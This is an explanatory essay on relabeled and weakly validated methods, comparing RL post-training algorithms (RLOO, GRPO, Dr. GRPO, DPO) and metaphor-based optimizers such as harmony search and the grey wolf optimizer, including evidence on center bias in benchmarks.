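# Detecting relabeled and weakly validated techniques in AI alignment research

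## What relabeling and weak validation are

AI alignment research develops methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Even if a paper's mathematics is correct and its code runs, the method it proposes may be relabeled or weakly validated. Relabeling means presenting an existing procedure as new under a different name. Weak validation means offering evidence too weak to support the paper's claims. Both problems also occur in other fields. In mathematical optimization, researchers have spent years sorting through hundreds of algorithms named after animals, many of which added little to older ones.

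A small example comes from post-training, which turns a pretrained language model (one that has only learned to continue text) into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into supervised training on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The best-known preference method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect people's judgments of which responses are better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

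In that last step a raw score means little, because a middling score is good news on a hard prompt and bad news on an easy one. Training algorithms therefore compute an "advantage", the response's reward minus some reference value, and make responses with a positive advantage more likely. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, drew several answers to the same input and used the average reward of the other answers as the reference. They were training a model to find short tours between cities. The technique later became known in language-model training as RLOO, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

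$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Six years later Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO, a correction to a popular algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO drops the division, along with a separate adjustment for response length, which leaves

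$$\tilde{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j$$

Multiplying the Dr. GRPO advantage by $G/(G-1)$ and moving response $i$'s own reward out of the sum gives exactly the RLOO formula, as Lambert shows. If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, Dr. GRPO gives the rewarded response an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25, while RLOO gives 1 and −1/3. Each RLOO value is 4/3 times the Dr. GRPO value, and adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, cancels the difference.

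Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO a "new optimization algorithm" in their main text, but disclose in an appendix that its method of scoring responses (the advantage) matches RLOO's. The two algorithms still differ, because Dr. GRPO limits how far one update can move the model and plain RLOO does not. But a reader who went by the names would think they also score responses differently.

### Relabeling and what it is confused with

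Relabeling means presenting a procedure as new when it is the same as an earlier one, or a trivial variant of it, whether or not the authors knew of the earlier work or credited it.

Plagiarism differs from relabeling in that it is a failure to give credit. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research documents written by AI. The experts scored overlap from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). For 24% of the documents, they gave a 4 or 5 that the earlier papers' authors then confirmed. Including cases where those authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. Gupta and Pruthi call these documents plagiarized because they reuse methods without acknowledging the source. But the scale measures overlap, so it would work just as well for relabeling. A method that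 scores 5 may be relabeled without being plagiarized if it cites the earlier work.

Relabeling can result from independent rediscovery. In 1994 the nutrition scholar Mary Tai published "Tai's model" for measuring the area under a blood-sugar curve. It was the trapezoidal rule, which Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE. Tai told critics that she had worked the method out independently, which may well be true. Even an independent rediscovery counts as relabeling until the researchers find the earlier work and acknowledge it.

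A real variant changes what a method does in a way that retuning can't undo. RLOO's advantage includes a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which is the same for every prompt with the same number of responses, so a single learning rate can absorb it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so it changes how much each prompt counts, giving extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that standardizing RLOO's advantage yields GRPO's advantage exactly, so the two differ only in that operation.

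The differences between training algorithms can look small on paper. When developers take several training steps on one batch of responses, the model starts to differ from the version that generated them, and algorithms correct for this with the ratio of new to old probabilities. GRPO computes a ratio for every token (a word or piece of a word) and can drop a token from the update if its ratio has moved too far. Its successor, GSPO, computes one ratio for the whole response. CISPO caps the ratio but keeps every token in the update. Lambert notes that GSPO and CISPO both came from organizations training very large models, where per-token ratios are unstable, and that smaller academic experiments may show less benefit. Someone who tested them only on a small model could easily mistake them for relabelings.

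Other papers describe known procedures in new terms and add understanding by doing so. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates three algorithms through the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. The analysis sets aside the algorithms' other differences, such as how they treat length, but within that limit a practitioner can use it to decide which difference to test. A reframing can also lead to a new procedure, as when rewriting the RLHF objective produced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

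### Weak validation

Whether evidence is too thin depends on the claim. Most of the evidence in this field comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which let researchers compare methods by number. A benchmark score for a new method means little without a baseline, the simpler or older method that serves as the comparison. (The "baseline" in the title of the 2019 paper is something else, the reference value subtracted from a reward.)

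Some papers have no baseline, and others have one that nobody tried to make work well, which can make a technique look much better than it is. Liu and colleagues tested a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before any reinforcement learning. Averaged over five benchmarks, it scored 7.9% when they wrapped each question in a widely used prompt template and 33.1% when they gave it the bare question. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning then brought the model to about 40% from either starting point. The gain was about 32 points over the score with the template but only about 7 over the score without it, so much of the larger gain came from undoing damage caused by the template.

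A missing ablation is harder to notice. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether that part matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined methods that train a model to agree with itself, some of which generate candidate outputs and select among them by score. The paper's theory predicted that selection would drive the effect on alignment, and without an ablation the effect would have been attributed to selection. When the researchers removed the selection step, the effect was about as strong or stronger, and they traced it to a shift in the data that the labeling process had caused.

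Chance is another source of error. Training involves random draws, such as the order of the examples and the responses the model samples, which are fixed by a number called the random seed. Running the same method with another seed changes the score a little. A difference between two methods is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large; a common threshold is one time in twenty. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports a small comparison in which RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO 65.3%, with GRPO ahead on one of the three benchmarks. A gap of 0.4 points could easily be luck. The paper claims only that RLOO was reliable for its purposes, not that it was superior, and the evidence is adequate for that claim. The same results would be weak validation for a claim that RLOO is the better algorithm.

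Finally, a benchmark may measure something other than what its users think. With the template mentioned above, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0%, against 38.2% with no template. The model had the same mathematical knowledge in both tests, so the zero reflected its reaction to the format. Response length can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's length adjustment penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one, so the algorithm itself pushes wrong answers to grow longer. Researchers had often read the growing length of responses during training as a sign of emerging reasoning.

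Relabeling and weak validation are independent of each other. An old method can work very well. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), a web-search agent performed better when its developers replaced GRPO with the older RLOO and left the other settings alone. That result seems at odds with the near-tie above and with the advice in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, that a switch to RLOO should be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind". The swap changed more than the advantage formula, which probably explains the difference. This version of RLOO trained only on responses from the current model, while GRPO reused older ones. Two full training systems can therefore produce different results even if their formulas are equivalent. A new idea can also be published with hardly any testing. A relabeled method needs a citation and perhaps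 a return to its old name, while a weakly validated one needs more experiments.

### Methods that work on a model's internals

Many alignment methods use a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, without changing how the model is trained. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect, for instance, whether a sentence is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of early probing to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether they could read properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

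Steering changes a model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a version in which researchers show the model material related to a concept, such as honesty, and find the direction in its activations associated with it. They then add that direction to strengthen the concept or subtract it to weaken it.

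A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to represent each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, so that they can monitor or adjust it.

### Why the faults matter for safety

The most obvious harm is wasted effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four AI agents surveyed the literature before other agents proposed any method, so that those agents would not reinvent earlier work. People working under deadline often don't have this kind of help.

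A new name can also hide what earlier researchers learned about a method, because someone who knows only the new name will probably not search for older findings and criticism. Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs rest on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning. They also describe how language and vision researchers worked on related questions as if in separate fields, sometimes with similar techniques. Disputes over whether a model's attention patterns explain its outputs repeated earlier ones about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence a result.

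For safety, the worst consequence is false confidence. Developers increasingly rely on defense in depth, the use of several safeguards in the expectation that one will hold if others fail. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with probability $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability stays at one in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Two safeguards that are the same procedure under different names come close to perfect correlation.

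Distinct procedures can share failures too. In a theoretical and tentative analysis, Dung and Mai found that RLHF, a version of it with AI feedback, and the training of strong models by weaker ones share almost all of the seven failure conditions they considered. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment with software in which Knight and Leveson tested programs written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same with code from twelve AI models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. Showing that two safeguards are different procedures is therefore only the first step in showing that they protect independently.

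### The kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence below bears on a different question, and few of them can expose both faults.

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Part-by-part comparison | Does each component of the new method match a component of an older one? |
| Equivalence proof | Do two methods share an objective, gradient or optimum, and under what assumptions? |
| Controlled rerun | Does the reported improvement survive when both methods get the same model, data and tuning? |
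| Simple baseline | Does a cheaper or older method do as well? |
| Ablation or null control | Does the result remain when researchers remove the credited ingredient, or put something random or trivial in its place? |
| Tracing of earlier literature | Who described the idea before, and under what name? |
| Benchmark audit | Does the score track safety or something else? |
| Count | How many proposed methods repeat earlier ones? |
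| Record of editorial rules and reviews | Which practices catch either fault before publication? |

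## Comparing algorithms part by part: the metaphor-based optimizers

The dispute over animal-themed algorithms belongs to mathematical optimization, the search for the best solution among many possible ones, such as the cheapest set of pipes that will supply a city with water. An objective function scores each candidate solution, here by the cost of the pipes. Exact algorithms guarantee the best solution but would take far too long on many practical problems. Heuristics look for a good solution in a reasonable time, without that guarantee. A metaheuristic is a general recipe that programmers can adapt to build heuristics for many different problems.

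Some of the most successful metaheuristics started from a metaphor. Simulated annealing, introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 1983, is modeled on the slow cooling of metal. A search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at the first solution that no small change can improve. Simulated annealing can escape such solutions because it sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that shrinks as a "temperature" setting falls. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of solutions, combine the better ones and add random changes. Ant colony optimization builds many solutions in parallel and keeps a "pheromone" value for each element, which makes the elements of good solutions more likely to appear again. Sörensen (2013) wrote the best-known attack on later metaphors, *Metaheuristics: the metaphor exposed*, but credits these three methods with adding new ideas to the field.

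### The Bestiary

In 2014 a paper on "Cat Swarm Optimisation" prompted Campelo and Aranha to start the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary, a humorous online catalog of metaphor-based optimizers. *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary* reports that researchers published a few new metaphors a year between 2000 and 2008, more than one a month from 2009 to 2013, and about two a month after 2014. The later entries include zombies, reincarnation and volleyball, along with four methods based on whales and three on football. By late 2021 the Bestiary had more than 260 entries, and dozens more were waiting for Campelo and Aranha to check them.

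Other researchers have made longer lists. Molina and colleagues found as many as 360 metaphors in 2020, and Ma and colleagues listed more than 500 in 2023. *Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) also puts the total above 500 and reports that it was still growing steadily.

These counts of names don't show how many of the algorithms repeat older ones. The Bestiary includes respected methods alongside absurd ones. Oskay, in *When Optimization Meets Clickbait*, quotes Campelo and Aranha's description of "a few good creatures" that are "vastly outnumbered by mindless beasts". Campelo and Aranha expect that close study would find reinvented ideas in many, if not most, of the algorithms, but that is a judgment from their reading of the literature.

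They also looked at who publishes the methods and where. At least 40 authors had created two or more, and the six most prolific had created between six and ten each. Many of the papers appeared in engineering journals and other applied venues, whose reviewers may not know the optimization literature. One biomedical journal published a "COVID-19 optimisation algorithm" that addressed no medical problem. The rationale in its abstract was, in effect, that the pandemic was overloading hospitals and the world therefore needed an efficient optimizer.

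### Restating an algorithm in standard terms

Sörensen opens with an imaginary physics paper that calls quarks "meat", electrons "vegetables" and atoms "dishes", and announces a new theory of matter. Physicists would not take it seriously, but Sörensen argues that optimization journals regularly publish its equivalent. The new words make a paper hard to read for anyone outside the small group that uses them, and they hide what the algorithm has in common with earlier ones. Good ideas that come without a colorful story get less attention. One of Sörensen's examples is switching between several kinds of small change, so that when one kind can't improve a solution, another still might.

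Translating the metaphors into plain terms can reveal that two algorithms share an operation. In one algorithm, a bird throws a cuckoo's egg out of its nest, and in another, a scout bee goes looking for food. Campelo and Aranha point out that both stories describe generating a new random solution when the search has stalled.

Critics who want to show that an algorithm is old follow a procedure much like the one Sörensen recommends to designers. They first rewrite the algorithm without its metaphor, so that a "nest" or a "wolf" becomes a solution. Next they split it into the components that store solutions, combine them, change them at random and decide which to keep. For each component, they look for an older one that performs the same calculation. Finally, they check whether the older components, put together in the same order, give the whole algorithm, because two algorithms can share every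 component and still connect them differently.

### Harmony search

Harmony search, which Geem and colleagues published in 2001, takes its metaphor from jazz musicians improvising together. The algorithm keeps a "harmony memory", a fixed-size set of solutions that are initially random. It then repeatedly "improvises" a new solution, one variable at a time. For each variable, it either draws a random value from the whole allowed range or copies the value from a randomly chosen solution in memory. It may then shift a copied value by a small random amount, a step called pitch adjustment. If the new solution is better than the worst one in memory, it replaces that one.

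Let $h$ be the probability of copying from memory and $p$ the probability of nudging a copied value. The new value of variable $k$ is then

$$x'_k = \begin{cases} \text{a random value from the allowed range} & \text{with probability } 1-h \\ x_{j,k} & \text{with probability } h(1-p) \\ x_{j,k} + \delta & \text{with probability } hp \end{cases}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is the value of variable $k$ in memory member $j$, and $\delta$ is a small random number. The algorithm picks $j$ separately for each variable. With $h = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, a variable gets a new value 10% of the time, an unchanged copy 63% of the time and a slightly changed copy 27% of the time.

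Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms that Rechenberg and Schwefel developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In the version written $(\mu+1)$, a population of $\mu$ parents produces one offspring per round. Recombination builds the offspring from the parents' values, and mutation changes it at random. The plus sign means that the offspring competes with the parents, and the best $\mu$ of the $\mu+1$ solutions survive.

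To compare the two algorithms, suppose each must choose $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 10 to minimize $(x-3)^2 + (y-7)^2$. Both use the same random draws and start with the same three solutions: A = (2, 9), which scores 5; B = (4, 4), which scores 10; and C = (8, 6), which scores 26.

| Step | Harmony search | $(\mu+1)$ evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Storing solutions | The harmony memory holds A, B and C | The population of $\mu = 3$ parents is A, B and C |
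| Combining | Copying from memory takes $x = 2$ from A and $y = 6$ from C | Recombination takes $x = 2$ from A and $y = 6$ from C |
| Random change | Pitch adjustment adds 0.5 to $x$, giving (2.5, 6) | Mutation adds (0.5, 0), giving (2.5, 6) |
| Scoring | The new harmony scores 1.25 | The offspring scores 1.25 |
| Keeping and discarding | 1.25 beats the worst score in memory, so the new harmony replaces C | Of the scores 1.25, 5, 10 and 26, the best three survive, so C drops out |

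Both algorithms end the round with A, B and (2.5, 6). An evolution strategy can also produce the occasional fresh value by using a mutation that sometimes replaces a value outright. If its mutation rule uses the three probabilities above, the evolution strategy behaves like harmony search on every round.

Dennis Weyland made this case against harmony search in 2010. *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm* (Weyland, 2015) formally proves that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies. The best harmony search algorithm therefore cannot outperform the best evolution strategy, though harmony search could still be a good choice within that family or beat a particular evolution strategy. Weyland argues, however, that more than a decade of research on harmony search had produced no other novelty, and sees no reason to keep it as a separate framework. Weyland also reimplemented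 a harmony search method for solving sudoku puzzles and found the published results flawed.

The method kept spreading despite the criticism. Sörensen reports that a Google Scholar search for "harmony search" returned just over 500 results in 2010 and almost 3,000 in 2012.

### Geem's reply

Geem rejected Weyland's conclusion in a 2010 reply, *Survival of the Fittest Algorithm or the Novelest Algorithm?* Geem first argued that evolution strategies were for continuous variables, such as the settings of a model, while harmony search was for discrete choices, such as the order in which a salesperson visits cities. The two methods do differ in this way historically, but the steps of harmony search are the same for either kind of variable. Its users have also applied it to continuous variables. Sörensen quotes a sentence from the harmony search literature in which notes are drawn from the range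 between 0 and $2\pi$.

Geem's second argument was about parents. He acknowledged knowing little about evolution strategies and did not find the $(\mu+1)$ form on Wikipedia. A survey by one of the founders of evolution strategies briefly describes this form, with two randomly chosen parents producing the offspring. Harmony search never picks two parents, since each variable may come from a different member of the memory. Geem is right that harmony search differs from that version, but evolution strategies also have a form called global discrete recombination, in which every variable can come from any member of the population. *An analysis of why cuckoo search does not bring any novel ideas* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) lists it among the common forms and cites a 1997 handbook, four years older than harmony search. Sörensen concludes from Geem's reply that the inventors of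 harmony search had reinvented an old method without knowing it, which would make it relabeling but not plagiarism.

Geem also warned that resemblances are easy to find. Some listeners can't tell Haydn from Mozart, and two Christian denominations may look alike once someone adjusts the liturgy of one of them. All metaheuristics combine a broad search with a local one, so at a high enough level they are all the same. This is a serious objection to part-by-part comparison in general, but it fails as a defense of harmony search, because the match there extends to each calculation and its probability. The objection is stronger against comparisons that match only ideas.

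Geem's last point was that algorithms should stay in use because they perform well, not because they are novel. Someone who only needs a good water network might well agree. But this defense depends entirely on the quality of the experiments used to show that an algorithm performs well.

### Wolves, cuckoos and islands

The grey wolf optimizer, one of the most popular of the new algorithms, had 8,468 citations by June 2022. Its metaphor is a hunting pack in which the three best solutions are the alpha, beta and delta wolves. *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) compares it with particle swarm optimization, which dates from 1995. Particle swarm optimization moves a group of solutions ("particles") around the search space and pulls each one toward good positions that it and its neighbors have found.

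For a single variable, the grey wolf optimizer moves a solution from $x$ to

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{3}, \qquad s_k = b_k - \varphi\,(2r_k-1)\,\lvert 2q_k b_k - x\rvert$$

where $b_1, b_2, b_3$ are the positions of the three best solutions, $r_k$ and $q_k$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\varphi$ falls from 2 to 0 during the run. A 2011 version of particle swarm also averages three points:

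$$c = \frac{x + P + L}{3}, \qquad P = x + \alpha_1 u_1 (p - x), \qquad L = x + \alpha_2 u_2 (l - x)$$

Here $p$ is the best position this particle has found, $l$ is the best its neighborhood has found, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are random, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are settings.

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues conclude that the grey wolf optimizer is particle swarm under another name, but they note several differences. Every wolf follows the same three leaders, whereas each particle uses its own history and neighborhood. The average becomes the wolf's new position, while particle swarm draws a random point from a region centered on it. The wolves also have no velocity, the term that keeps a particle moving in its previous direction. The critics find other precedents for some of these features, including a simpler kind of particle swarm that moves solutions to an average. The match is looser than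 the one for harmony search, because the critics trace each idea to an earlier source, but no choice of settings in the two formulas above turns one into the other.

They reach similar conclusions about the other five algorithms in their title, tracing four to particle swarm and the antlion optimizer to evolution strategies. The whale algorithm combines the formulas of the grey wolf and moth-flame algorithms and shares an author with each.

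Cuckoo search posed a different problem because it had two versions. In the published description, each round changes one randomly chosen solution and compares the result with another randomly chosen one. In the code that its inventors released, each round changes every solution and compares each result with its own original. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues used the code, and matched its random changes and its method of keeping the better of each pair to an evolution strategy from 1981. The changes come from a Lévy distribution, which produces mostly small steps and a few very large ones. Evolution strategies had used that distribution since 2002, before cuckoo search appeared in 2009.

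The remaining step adds a random fraction of the difference between two solutions to a third, which is the central operation of differential evolution, a method from 1997. Cuckoo search applies this step at the end of each round, while evolution strategies normally recombine at the beginning. According to the analysis, the order makes little difference over many rounds, except that cuckoo search has to score its solutions twice per round, which wastes computing time. The analysis also contains a mistake. According to the text, setting the parameter $p_a$ to 0 switches recombination off, but under the printed formula, that value applies recombination to every variable. The mistake doesn't affect the match between components, but it shows that critics' algebra needs checking too.

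Dan Simon proposed biogeography-based optimization in 2008, using the movement of species between islands as a model for solutions that copy values from one another. In 2011 he and his colleagues showed that it generalizes a genetic algorithm with global uniform recombination, in which each variable of a new solution can come from any member of the population. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues present this as a case where even a careful, well-motivated metaphor led to something essentially equivalent to an older method. But unlike harmony search, which is a special case within an older family, biogeography-based optimization contains the older method and may add something to it.

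### How the new algorithms came to look good

Paper after paper finds a new algorithm superior even when it is a special case of an old one, largely because of which rivals it is tested against. Campelo and Aranha describe papers that compare a new metaphor-based algorithm only with other metaphor-based algorithms, sometimes only those based on similar animals, such as other mammals. These papers leave out the best existing methods for the problem. Many authors also tune their own algorithm much more carefully than its competitors.

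Sörensen blames a publishing culture that treats research as an "up-the-wall game", in which the only aim is to climb higher than the last player. Some researchers tune their settings separately for each test problem. Some even try different random seeds and report only the best run, so their results partly reflect luck. In a review of water network design, De Corte and Sörensen found that authors had tested their algorithms on only three or four very small networks. None of the algorithms did better than a simple procedure that can be explained in one paragraph, although the most complicated took almost seven pages to explain.

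The test problems can also favor an algorithm. Researchers often use standard mathematical functions with known lowest points, and for many of these functions that point is where every variable equals zero. The allowed range usually extends equally far above and below zero, so zero is also its center. An algorithm that drifts toward the center, a tendency critics call center bias, will therefore find the answer even if it searches poorly.

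Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, followed up a 2022 paper on this flaw by testing each algorithm on 13 standard functions with 30 variables. Kůdela then shifted every function by 10% of its range and ran the algorithm again. A method without center bias should do about equally well both times. For each function, Kůdela divided the average error after the shift by the average error before it, then took the geometric mean of the 13 ratios, which limits the influence of a single extreme result. A mean above 10 counted as center bias.

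Of 90 algorithms published between 1987 and 2022, 47 failed. The earliest algorithm to fail dated from 2012, and most of the recent ones failed.

| Algorithm | Year | Mean ratio (above 10 fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm optimization | 1995 | 0.97 |
| Differential evolution | 1997 | 0.97 |
| Harmony search | 2001 | 1.0 |
| Biogeography-based optimization | 2008 | 0.64 |
| Cuckoo search | 2009 | 1.1 |
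| Grey wolf optimizer | 2014 | 889,000 |
| Whale optimization algorithm | 2016 | 1,870 |
| Runge Kutta optimizer | 2021 | 73,600 |

Relabeling and center bias are separate faults, since harmony search and cuckoo search are relabeled methods that easily pass the test for center bias. The Runge Kutta optimizer fails it badly, even though its inventors avoided metaphor and criticized "cliché" algorithms that imitate animals.

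The ratio measures how much an algorithm benefits from the standard functions, so an algorithm with a high ratio can still outperform its rivals. On the Rastrigin function, the Runge Kutta optimizer had essentially no error before the move and an error of 29.9 after it. Basic differential evolution had an error of 398 both times, so the biased method still did much better. LSHADE, a stronger descendant of differential evolution, had errors of 10.8 and 11.0. The Runge Kutta optimizer seems to beat LSHADE on the original function, but its error is nearly three times as large once a bias toward the center no longer helps. The cutoff of 10 is also somewhat arbitrary. An algorithm named after moths passed with a ratio of 8.4 and one called Jaya failed with 11.9, though most failures were far above 10.

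The grey wolf formula shows where such a bias can come from. Particle swarm multiplies the difference between two positions by a random number, so the result is zero for a particle already at the best known position. The grey wolf optimizer multiplies the leader's position by a random number before subtracting the wolf's position. If the wolf is at the leader's position, the term $\lvert 2q_k b_k - x\rvert$ becomes $\lvert b_k\rvert \, \lvert 2q_k - 1\rvert$, which averages half the leader's distance from zero. The average is 50 when the leader is at 100 and 0.5 when it is at 1. This random disturbance shrinks as a solution approaches zero, so the algorithm can converge there much more precisely than anywhere else.

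The grey wolf optimizer differs from particle swarm in a way that no retuning of particle swarm would reproduce, so it is a real variant rather than a relabeling, though one with a defect that particle swarm lacks. The part-by-part comparison correctly traces its ideas to particle swarm, but the two algorithms behave differently.

*A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) points out that many versions of older algorithms, including genetic algorithms, particle swarm and differential evolution, have also exploited optima at the center of the search space. It recommends shifting the benchmark functions, as newer collections do.

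Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, applied Kůdela's test, with fewer variables, to 330 algorithms designed by people and 329 written by language models. The test flagged 46% of the human-designed algorithms with five variables and 48% with ten, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. These rates don't fairly compare human and machine design, because most of the machine-written algorithms had been selected from many candidates, while the human-designed ones came from software libraries with their default settings. Results also depended on the implementation. On one shifted function, the grey wolf optimizer had an error of about 0.001 in one library and 6,500 in another.

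The same researchers tested how bias gets into an algorithm. A language model repeatedly wrote new optimizers, and a program kept those with the best scores. In 20 runs the test functions had their lowest points at or near the center, and in another 20 the program moved those points at random. With ten variables, the test flagged five of the final algorithms from the first group as biased and none from the second, a difference that is not statistically significant after correction ($p = 0.094$). Biased code took the lead at some point in six runs of the first group and survived to the end in five of them. It also took the lead in three runs of the second group but was always replaced before the end. The numbers are small, but they suggest that center bias can spread unintentionally if researchers keep whatever scores well on a flawed benchmark.

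### What matching parts cannot settle

Comparing algorithms part by part requires judging how large a change must be to count as new. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues knew of no earlier particle swarm that assigned influences exactly as the moth-flame algorithm does, by matching each solution to another according to rank. They still denied that this method was novel, because evolutionary algorithms had long used ranks to select solutions and a similar particle swarm already existed. A more lenient reader could call it a new combination of old parts. Most inventions fit that description, so a further test is needed to tell trivial combinations from useful ones.

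An evolution strategy can use almost any rule for recombination and mutation, so a new algorithm can easily qualify as a special case. A specific match, such as the one for harmony search, is therefore much more informative than membership in the broad family of evolution strategies. De Armas and colleagues have begun to develop numerical measures of similarity between metaheuristics. These could make comparisons more consistent, but someone would still have to choose the similarity cutoff.

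The "no free lunch" theorems state that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Some inventors of new algorithms cite them to argue that, since no algorithm is best for everything, there is always reason to develop another. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues call this a misunderstanding. The theorems apply equally to all algorithms, including exact copies, so they can't show that a new algorithm differs from its predecessors or suits any real problem better.

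The known dissections also give little evidence of how common relabeling is. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues name 15 algorithms that critics have examined and found to be minor variations or rebrandings, about 3% of the more than 500 published. Critics did not choose them at random. The six in the grey wolf paper, for example, were chosen because they were highly cited and dealt with continuous problems. Popular algorithms might be more original than the rest, or they might just have more appealing metaphors.

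Comparing parts also cannot measure the effect of a difference between algorithms. The random factor in the grey wolf formula looks like a minor detail, and only an experiment with shifted functions showed its effect. Sörensen recommends that designers run ablations as well. Campelo, Aranha and colleagues have published an open letter against the trend of metaphor-based optimizers, and several journals have tightened their rules.

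## Proofs that two training methods are equivalent

People can compare two algorithms part by part and still disagree about how much they must differ for one to count as new. Algebra can settle some of these disagreements for preference-training methods, because most of these methods reduce to a single formula.

Two training methods can be "equivalent" in several senses. If they have the same gradient, they change the model in the same way at every step, so they are one procedure under two names. If they have the same optimum, perfect training would produce the same model, but the methods can update the model differently and end with different results. If they belong to the same family, one general formula yields both, but they may have little else in common. Only matching gradients are enough by themselves to show relabeling.

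### From RLHF to DPO

In RLHF, a model trained only to please the reward model would drift toward odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

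Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from this objective and found a way to optimize it without a separate reward model. They took the optimal model from earlier work, which they credit:

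$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the formula for the reward:

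$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Human choices come in through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as $\operatorname{sigmoid}(r_w-r_l)$, where $\operatorname{sigmoid}(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The probability becomes $\operatorname{sigmoid}(z)$, with

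$$z=\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the model's probability of writing $y$ divided by the reference model's, and its logarithm is the log-ratio for $y$.

DPO adjusts the model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(z)$ over the dataset.

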